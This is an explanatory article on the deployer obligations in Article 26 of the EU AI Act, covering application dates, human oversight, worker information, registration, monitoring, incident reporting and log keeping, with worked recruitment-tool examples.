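# Article 26 of the EU AI Act: what organisations using high-risk AI systems must do

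## Who is bound by Article 26, and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists the law's four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are one level below banned practices. They are lawful, but only under the Act's strictest conditions.

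The Act splits responsibility for high-risk AI systems between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is a person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a software company that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to rank job applicants is a deployer. Providers are responsible for the system's design, testing and documentation. Article 26 sets out the deployer's obligations.

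The table condenses its twelve paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full.

| Para. | Duty | Who bears it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take measures to ensure use in line with the instructions for use | Every deployer | Throughout use |
| 2 | Assign human oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | Every deployer | From first use |
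| 3 | No new duty: other legal duties continue, and deployers stay free to organise their own resources | – | – |
| 4 | Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative | Deployers that control the input data | Whenever they control what goes in |
| 5 | Monitor the system; report risks and suspend use; report serious incidents | Every deployer, with special rules for financial institutions and police | During use, and when a risk or incident comes to light |
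| 6 | Keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Deployers that control the logs | Once the system generates logs |
| 7 | Inform workers' representatives and affected workers | Employers | Before use at the workplace |
| 8 | Meet registration duties; do not use an unregistered system | Public authorities and EU bodies | Before use |
| 9 | Draw on the provider's information for a data protection impact assessment | Deployers that must carry out such an assessment | When they carry it out |
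| 10 | Seek authorisation to search recorded material for a suspect or convicted person by biometric means; document uses; report yearly | Deployers of such systems, chiefly police | In advance or within 48 hours; then yearly |
| 11 | Tell people that they are subject to the system | Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people | When they use the system for such decisions |
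| 12 | Cooperate with the authorities | Every deployer | When an authority takes action on the system |

The duties in Article 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, without changing the article's wording. Whether the duties will then apply to an organisation depends on its role, the system's classification, and whether anything it has done to the system has made it a provider.

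### Deployers inside and outside the EU

The Act covers deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers deployers in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act therefore covers a staffing agency in Singapore that ranks candidates with AI and sends the shortlist to a client in Lisbon, even if its staff and servers are all in Asia. Article 2 sets no minimum volume of output.

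An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use", so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system and runs it under its own name is both.

The Act does not cover some AI systems, including those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Its exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones.

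### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I. It applies only where that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

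The other route, in Article 6(2), is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are quite specific. They include credit scoring of individuals but not the detection of financial fraud, and remote biometric identification but not checks that someone is who they claim to be.

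An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider decides whether the system is exempt, documents that decision and must still register the system. Deployers have no formal part in the decision, which leaves them somewhat exposed. Article 6 sets an objective test, so a provider's mistaken conclusion would not by itself release the deployer from Article 26, though an authority would presumably consider it when deciding whether the deployer was negligent.

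General-purpose systems such as chatbots are harder to classify because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the provider's marketing promotes the excluded uses.

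### AI in regulated products

Article 26 does not apply to high-risk AI systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which include aircraft, cars, ships' equipment and trains. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to these systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery into this group and requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. The provisions it lists for the Commission to reflect there concern the system's design and the provider's duties, so the new requirements probably won't include a copy of Article 26 for factories that run AI-controlled machinery.

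Section A covers medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment, among others. The Act applies to these products, but the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Article 26 is not among the articles it may limit, so a hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic device keeps all its deployer duties even if the manufacturer's duties are reduced. Limits could still affect deployers indirectly, because they may apply to the articles on logging, instructions for use and the design of human oversight, all of which a deployer needs from the provider in order to comply.

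### Becoming a provider under Article 25

A deployer that alters a system or its label can become subject to the provider's obligations. Article 25 lists three ways this can happen.

- **Rebranding.** A recruitment agency licenses a high-risk CV-ranking tool and puts its own name on it. The agency becomes the provider, although the two companies may allocate the obligations differently by contract.
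- **Substantial modification.** A bank retrains a bought credit-scoring model on its own loan records. The provider's conformity assessment did not foresee this, and the system no longer meets the Act's accuracy requirements. Moving a high-risk system to a different purpose from the one assessed also counts as a substantial modification.
- **Change of purpose.** A university takes a chatbot that is not high-risk and makes it the means of grading exams, which is an Annex III use.

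In the chatbot case, the university's duties depend on the provider's paperwork. If the provider did not clearly exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would treat the chatbot as already high-risk, and the university would be an ordinary deployer under Article 26. If the provider clearly excluded them, the university has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. It also remains a deployer, because it still uses the system under its own authority.

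It would also lack help from the original provider, which normally has to cooperate with the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. That duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

It is unclear how much it takes to "modify" a purpose. A teacher who pastes one essay into a chatbot has used it outside its intended purpose, but that may not mean the school has modified that purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will cover all three situations in more detail.

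### The dates and why they moved

Article 26 is in Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act. Under the amended Article 113, that section applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through Annex I. The previous dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which changed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

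In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: standards, common specifications and guidance were not ready, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Harmonised standards matter because a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, with the rest still in development.

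These standards are mainly for providers. The delay affects deployers indirectly, because they must follow instructions that providers will write as part of their own compliance work. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not postpone Article 26 unless the legislators amended the Act again.

### Systems already in use

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the application date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. As amended, Article 111(2) refers to the date of application of Chapter III, which is imprecise because parts of that chapter have their own dates. The natural reading is December 2027 or August 2028, depending on how the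 system qualifies as high-risk.

The preamble to the Digital Omnibus adds that once one unit of a system has lawfully reached the EU market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model share the grace period as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys a recruitment tool in 2029 could therefore fall outside Article 26 if the same model first went on sale in 2026. The recital was clearly written for providers, but Article 111(2) covers all operators, so the same reasoning should apply to deployers. How long the grace period lasts in practice is uncertain because vendors update software constantly. A deployer will often need the vendor to tell it whether an update changed the design significantly.

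Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This deadline seems to cover only systems that predate the rules, because it appears in a paragraph about those systems. The Commission's draft guidelines also give the same date when they describe Article 111 before its amendment, so Cooley seems mistaken in presenting it as a new, extended deadline for public-sector systems generally. If a public authority starts using an Annex III system that first reaches the market in 2028, it has to comply from the start. A separate rule gives certain large EU databases, listed in Annex X, until 31 December 2030 if their AI components were in place before 2 August 2027.

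### Fines

Breaching Article 26 carries a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Digital Omnibus extended that rule to small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat too large to count as SMEs. A group with a turnover of €2 billion thus risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €20 million risks up to €600,000. When setting the fine, authorities must consider the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and the deployer's cooperation, among other factors.

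National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act against most deployers. The Commission's AI Office does so instead in some cases where the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the system's provider. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, and the European Data Protection Supervisor may fine EU institutions up to €750,000.

### Guidance so far

The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. Drafts appeared on 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as drafts on 30 July, although the Commission had by then adopted final guidelines on the Act's separate transparency rules. There was no sign of final classification guidelines in early autumn.

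The drafts cover only whether a system is high-risk. According to them, guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers will follow. The Commission had planned those for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a text republished on the Cypriot website EOC, but they appear not to have been issued either. The amended Article 96 expressly requires guidelines on Article 26 but sets no deadline for them. Even final guidelines would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

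## Preparing for first use: instructions, overseers, workers and registration

Until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 26, the provider's instructions for use will be a deployer's most specific guidance. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to those instructions. The European Commission's text of the article adds "pursuant to paragraphs 3 and 6". This is odd, because paragraph 3 preserves other legal duties and paragraph 6 is about logs. The reference seems to add nothing and is probably left over from the numbering of an earlier draft.

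### Turning the instructions into working rules

Article 13 requires the provider to supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. They must give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must also describe the human oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs. They have to cover input data requirements and performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", though these may be the facts an employer using a recruitment tool needs most.

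Staff cannot work directly from a document like this, so the deployer has to turn it into rules they can follow. In an invented example, an employer receives 12,000 job applications a year and buys a screening tool, which recommends rejecting 7,200 of them. The table shows how the employer might do this for some of the provider's statements.

| Provider's instructions | Employer's working rule |
|---|---|
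| Tested only on CVs in English and German | Recruiters read CVs in other languages without the tool |
| Intended for office jobs | The HR department disables the tool for warehouse and driving vacancies |
| Less accurate for people with long career breaks | The software sends these applications to a recruiter and hides the score |
| Scores are comparable only within one vacancy | Recruiters do not use scores to move candidates between vacancies |

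Where possible, it is safer to build a rule into the software than to rely on recruiters to remember it.

If the instructions also call for "appropriate human review" of rejections, that could mean reading every rejected application or only a sample. The employer should ask the provider which it means and get the answer in writing, preferably before signing the contract, when it has the most leverage. Article 26 gives deployers no right to better instructions. If the provider won't clarify, the employer can adopt the stricter reading, run its own trial or buy another product. It can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, since unclear instructions may breach the provider's own duty under Article 13.

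Vague instructions make a breach of Article 26(1) harder to prove, but Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's other legal duties. An employer that follows the instructions exactly can still break discrimination law. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the employer decides which staff review rejections and when.

### Choosing and equipping overseers

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act defines none of these terms. The best guide to them is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely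 too much on what a system recommends.

In the recruitment example, a competent overseer knows the vacancies well enough to tell a weak candidate from a good one with an unusual CV. Training has to cover this tool, including the groups for which it is less accurate. Authority means the overseer can reverse a rejection without asking a manager. The most important form of support is time, but the overseer also needs access to the full application and someone to call when the tool behaves strangely.

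An overseer may have authority only on paper. In the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how to do the overseer's job or who should have it, and that workplaces penalise the person who overrides the system. The first complaint is a fair description of Article 26, which leaves both matters to the deployer. The second concerns management, since an overseer whose bonus depends on the number of applications processed per hour has a good reason not to reverse rejections.

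Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which covers all staff who operate or use AI systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy. The Digital Omnibus softened this duty, according to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

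This change does not weaken Article 26(2). A general online course on AI might satisfy Article 4, but the person who reviews the 7,200 rejections must have the necessary competence and training.

### How much time does oversight take?

Suppose the employer appoints one overseer, who has 230 hours a year for the task. That leaves 1.9 minutes for each recommended rejection. If a proper review takes 3 minutes, the task needs 360 hours, so the employer is 130 hours short. It has three main options.

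- **More staff.** A second overseer could cover the missing 130 hours, which is about three and a half weeks of full-time work. The cost is modest for an employer of this size. But extra minutes do not guarantee attention or good judgement, and two overseers may apply different standards.
- **Fewer automated recommendations.** At 3 minutes each, the overseer can review 4,600 rejections. The employer could set the tool to recommend rejecting only the 4,600 weakest applications and send the other 2,600 to recruiters without a recommendation. The recruiters would then judge these applications for themselves, but at 3 minutes each they would need the same 130 hours.
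- **Sampled review.** The overseer could review a random 4,600 of the 7,200 rejections. This can reveal patterns, such as the tool rejecting people with career breaks, but 2,600 people would be rejected without anyone reading their applications. If 2% of the tool's recommendations were wrong, 144 people would be wrongly rejected, and even a perfect overseer would miss about 52 of them.

Sampling also creates a problem under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. The 2,600 unread rejections look very much like such decisions. On these figures, paying for the extra hours seems the best choice.

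The Act sets no minimum review time and does not expressly require a person to check every output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks and the context. But an employer that knows a review takes 3 minutes and allows only 1.9 minutes would struggle to show that it gave its overseer the necessary support.

### Evidence on whether oversight works

An overseer with enough time may still miss a biased recommendation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to make twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that involved repaying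 money. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

One group of 460 chose without AI. A second group of 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

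The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. In a shorter summary of the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. This reliance was weak, since random choices would match the advice about half the time, but it was enough to change the results. The professionals favoured women over men without AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

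The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, with people overriding the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred anyway. Training for overseers under Article 26(2) would miss this problem if it warned only about automation bias.

The experiment is clearly limited as a test of the Act because the stakes were a few euros, and the participants had no training in overseeing the system and no guidance on when to override it. It is better evidence about unprepared overseers than about the trained ones Article 26 requires. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described problems that would also arise in a real workplace. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on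 overriding and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

Practice does not necessarily make people better at oversight. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. They also give examples of successful oversight, including UK child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Those experts presumably knew their cases well, which supports the Act's emphasis on competence.

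*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. Asked how they reduced risks to fundamental rights, interviewees often cited human oversight, backed by staff training and clear instructions. Some systems flagged doubtful results for manual review, and some organisations let staff disregard the system's results when they thought it unreliable. In most cases it was unclear why organisations had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. The sample is small, and the interviews ended in early 2025, before most organisations had prepared for the Act.

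Better design might help. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest monitoring overrides for bias, giving overseers regular feedback and limiting overrides to matters that only a person can judge. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are sensible, but they came from interviews and workshops, and the experiment did not test them.

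A deployer can run its own test of the overseer before launch. The employer in the example could mix 50 recommendations it knows are wrong into a trial batch and count how many the overseer catches. It could also check whether the overseer overrides recommendations against men more often than those against women, or recommendations against locals more often than those against foreigners.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as wrong. A factual error, such as a missed qualification, is easy to identify, but fairness has competing definitions. A provider might design its tool to recommend equal shares of men and women, while the overseer thinks equally qualified people should have equal chances. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation of fairness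 would bind the deployer's overseer. The Act does not settle this. The employer should at least choose a definition before the trial and check it against discrimination law, which applies whatever the provider intended.

### Telling workers

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform both workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk system into service or using it at the workplace. Telling only the union or works council is therefore not enough, and workers without representatives must still be told. The article sets no notice period and requires only that workers be told they "will be subject to the use" of the system. An email the day before launch might satisfy this wording, but national rules on informing workers also apply and may require more.

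It is less clear who counts as an affected worker. Software that scores employees' performance plainly affects those employees. The screening tool in the example mostly assesses external applicants, who have a separate right to be informed. Existing staff who apply for another post through the tool are subject to it, but the recruiters who operate it probably are not, unless it also tracks their work. An employer can avoid the question with little effort by informing all of these employees.

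Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers but not to consult them. Informing means giving workers facts, whereas consulting means exchanging views with them, possibly early enough to influence the decision. The article gives workers no right to comment on the system, delay it or refuse it. Recital 92 makes clear that this requirement does not override duties to consult workers under other laws, such as the EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees.

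Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act's, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer and works council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Guidelines for selecting staff, including those drawn up with AI, also need the works council's consent. A German employer with a works council may therefore need an agreement, which can take months, where the AI Act alone would require only a notice.

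### Registration by public authorities

Article 26(8) requires public authorities and EU bodies, but not private employers, to comply with the registration duties in Article 49. The provider of an Annex III system registers itself and the system in the EU database. Before using the system, a public authority must register itself, select the system's entry and record its use. It must also give its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of any fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments it had to carry out.

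Most of the database is public, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Deployers in these areas also submit less information and leave out the summaries of their assessments. FRA notes that this limits outside scrutiny. A journalist could look up which city uses a tool to assess benefit claims, but not which police force uses one to assess evidence. Critical infrastructure systems are registered at national level instead.

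If a public authority finds that the system it plans to use is not in the EU database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. For a city council buying software to assess benefit claims, the simplest approach is to check the database before signing the contract. The council should read the entry rather than just confirm that one exists, because providers also register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. An entry shows that the provider supplied information, not that an authority tested the system.

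Article 26(8)'s ban on public authorities using unregistered high-risk systems is worded too broadly. Read literally, it covers every high-risk system, including AI in medical devices, which Article 49 does not require anyone to register. A public hospital could therefore never use a high-risk diagnostic device. The sensible reading is that the ban covers only systems that must be in the EU database, although the wording does not include that limit.

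### The two impact assessments

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A tool that screens 12,000 job applicants would almost certainly need one. Article 26(9) requires deployers that already have this duty to use the information the provider supplies under Article 13 when they carry out the assessment. Police and other law enforcement bodies must do the same for the equivalent assessment under the data protection directive that applies to them.

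The provider's information should help with the assessment by describing the tool's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. The employer has to establish for itself whether it needs the tool at all, and whether its applicants resemble the people on whom the provider tested it. It also remains responsible for the assessment if the provider's figures turn out to be wrong, which is another reason to question vague instructions early.

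Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they use Annex III systems, other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A private employer with a screening tool would therefore normally be exempt. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who could be harmed and how, what human oversight there will be, and what happens if things go wrong. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the duty to the European Parliament, which secured it in negotiations because the Commission's proposal did too little to protect fundamental rights. Organisations have little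 experience to build on, as none of the providers or deployers that FRA interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire with an explanatory notice (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

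## Running the system: input data, monitoring, incidents, logs and notice to those affected

Under Article 26(4), a deployer must ensure that the input data for a high-risk system are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Input data are the data the system receives or captures and uses to produce an output. In the recruitment example, they are the applicants' CVs and their answers on the application form.

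### Control over input data

The Act does not define control, and several parties often share it. The employer chooses the questions on the form and the vacancies that go through the tool, while applicants choose what to write. If the tool adds information from online profiles, the provider controls that part unless the employer can switch it off. It's safer to assume that an employer controls any setting it could change, even if it never opened the settings. "Exercises control" could be read more narrowly, but that would let an employer reduce its duty by neglecting the settings.

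Relevance is fairly simple to judge. A driving licence, for example, is irrelevant to most office jobs. "Sufficiently representative" is harder to interpret, because the Act also uses the phrase for training data and a single CV cannot be representative. The sensible reading is that the job applications as a group should resemble those for which the provider designed and tested the tool.

Suppose the provider releases a redesigned version on 6 December 2027, four days after Article 26 starts to apply to Annex III systems. The old version covered English and German, but the provider has validated the new one only on German-language CVs. The update also resets the employer's language filter, so the tool now scores every application. Of the 12,000 that arrive each year, 2,160 (18%) are in other languages, and the tool recommends rejecting 1,620 of these.

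The employer could have recruiters read all 2,160 without the tool, which would take 108 hours at 3 minutes each. The overseer would then have 1,620 fewer rejections to review, saving 81 hours, so the change adds a net 27 hours of work a year. Machine translation would be quicker, but the provider did not validate the tool on translated CVs either. Accepting only German CVs could amount to indirect discrimination where the job doesn't require German. The employer should use recruiters, because this adds only 27 hours and brings the employer back into line with the instructions for use, as Article 26(1) requires.

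### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The tool recommends rejecting 75% of the CVs in other languages but only 57% of the German ones (5,580 of 9,840). The gap is a warning sign, though the two groups may differ in their qualifications. The employer can calculate these rates without special permission, because the language of a CV, like sex, age and nationality, is not a special category of data under the GDPR. The GDPR generally prohibits processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation.

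Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, creates an exception for deployers. They may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extension on the ground that deployers' actions can also cause bias. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text sets out the conditions:

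- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The deployer limits re-use of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

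The first condition will often rule out collecting real data. The employer could write pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, run them through the tool and compare the scores. If that test is good enough, the employer doesn't need to ask applicants about their ethnic origin. The ban on access by other parties could also make it harder for an employer to use an outside specialist for the analysis. Under the GDPR, a contractor working on the employer's instructions is not a third party, but the term in Article 4a is "other parties", which may be broader.

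In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for this processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. Article 4a is one of the Act's general provisions, which already apply, so deployers can probably rely on it before December 2027.

Article 4a allows deployers to look for bias but expressly does not oblige them to. An obligation can still arise in other ways. For example, if the instructions for use require the employer to compare results between groups, that comparison becomes part of its monitoring duty.

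### Monitoring and its two triggers

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, but doesn't say how often. Where relevant, they must also pass information to the provider, which must run its own monitoring system under Article 72. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. Until then, a deployer can ask the provider what data it wants and how often.

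Two findings trigger further duties.

| | Possible risk | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to consider that use in line with the instructions may present a risk under Article 79(1) | The deployer identifies a serious incident |
| Whom to inform | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
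| How quickly | Without undue delay | Immediately |
| Suspension | Required | Not mentioned |
| Provider unreachable | The deployer may inform the distributor instead | Article 73 applies to the deployer, with the necessary changes |

Article 79(1) takes its concept of risk from product safety law. It covers systems that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for their purpose. The deployer needs only reason to consider that the system *may* present such a risk, not proof that it does.

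This trigger covers only use in line with the instructions. If the tool performs badly on English CVs, which the new instructions exclude, the employer has to correct its own mistake but does not, strictly speaking, have to suspend the tool. The definition of a serious incident also covers use outside the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would exclude incidents caused by wrong and unexpected use, but not those caused by reasonably foreseeable misuse. Scoring an English CV with a tool validated on German ones looks like foreseeable misuse.

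The text requires suspension only for a possible risk, which is odd because a serious incident is usually worse. The gap is small in practice, because most serious incidents also give the deployer reason to think that the system presents a risk, and the deployer must then suspend use. The gap remains where an employee's misuse caused the incident and the system itself seems sound.

Article 26(5) doesn't specify when a deployer may resume use. A cautious employer would wait for the provider's correction, repeat the test that revealed the problem and keep the results. Suspension would add only 20 hours of work a month, since recruiters would need 50 hours to read all 1,000 applications and the overseer already needs 30 to review the 600 recommended rejections. A hospital that suspends a diagnostic system might put patients at risk, but the article makes no exception for this, so the hospital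 needs a fallback procedure before it starts using the system.

### A serious incident, day by day

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
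- serious harm to property or the environment

The third is the most likely in recruitment. The definition doesn't require the breach to be serious, but the European Commission's draft would count only breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. The draft gives no figure for "large scale", but one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

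Article 73 normally requires the provider to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

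Here is how this might work for the employer.

- **Monday 6 March 2028.** The employer's test with paired CVs shows that the tool gives lower scores to applicants with Turkish names. This is reason to consider that the tool presents a risk, so the employer suspends it and informs the provider and the authority.
- **Wednesday 8 March, 10 a.m.** A check of past decisions shows that the overseer accepted the tool's recommendations to reject 40 well-qualified applicants with Turkish names. The employer identifies a serious incident and emails the provider at once, then informs the distributor and the authority the same morning.
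- **Thursday 9 March, 10 a.m.** The provider has not answered. Under the European Commission's draft, 24 hours without an answer makes a provider unreachable, and its obligations under Article 73 apply to the employer.
- **Friday 10 March.** The two-day limit expires if this is a widespread infringement. The employer can't tell whether the tool has rejected people in other countries, so it sends the authority an initial report, which Article 73 allows to be incomplete.
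- **Thursday 23 March.** The ordinary 15-day limit expires, counting from 8 March.

An authority might argue that the employer became aware on 6 March, which would bring the last two deadlines forward to 8 and 21 March, so the employer should use those dates. It should also take care with the check on 8 March, because sorting real applicants by the origin of their names may itself have to rely on Article 4a. The employer's report can give totals without naming anyone.

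The deployer must inform the provider "first" but doesn't have to wait for a reply before contacting the authority. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, so an employer that waited a full day for the provider would have used up all its time.

An organisation that takes over the provider's role under Article 73 must report the incident, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An employer using software on someone else's servers can do little of this, but it can preserve its logs, test results and correspondence, leave the settings unchanged and explain to the authority what it cannot investigate.

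The 24-hour rule is far from settled. The Act required guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. The draft is unfinished, because its list of situations in which a provider counts as unreachable contains the 24-hour rule and then an empty bullet point.

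Under Article 73, providers of medical devices, and providers of Annex III systems who are subject to equivalent reporting rules, must report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Article 26(5) does not set that limit for deployers, so a hospital that identifies a death linked to an AI device should still inform the manufacturer and the authority. A provider supervised by the AI Office reports to that office, but an unrelated employer using its system still informs the national authority.

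### Keeping logs for long enough

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. For each application, the recruitment tool's logs might include the score, when the tool gave it, the tool's version and whether the overseer overrode the score. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise.

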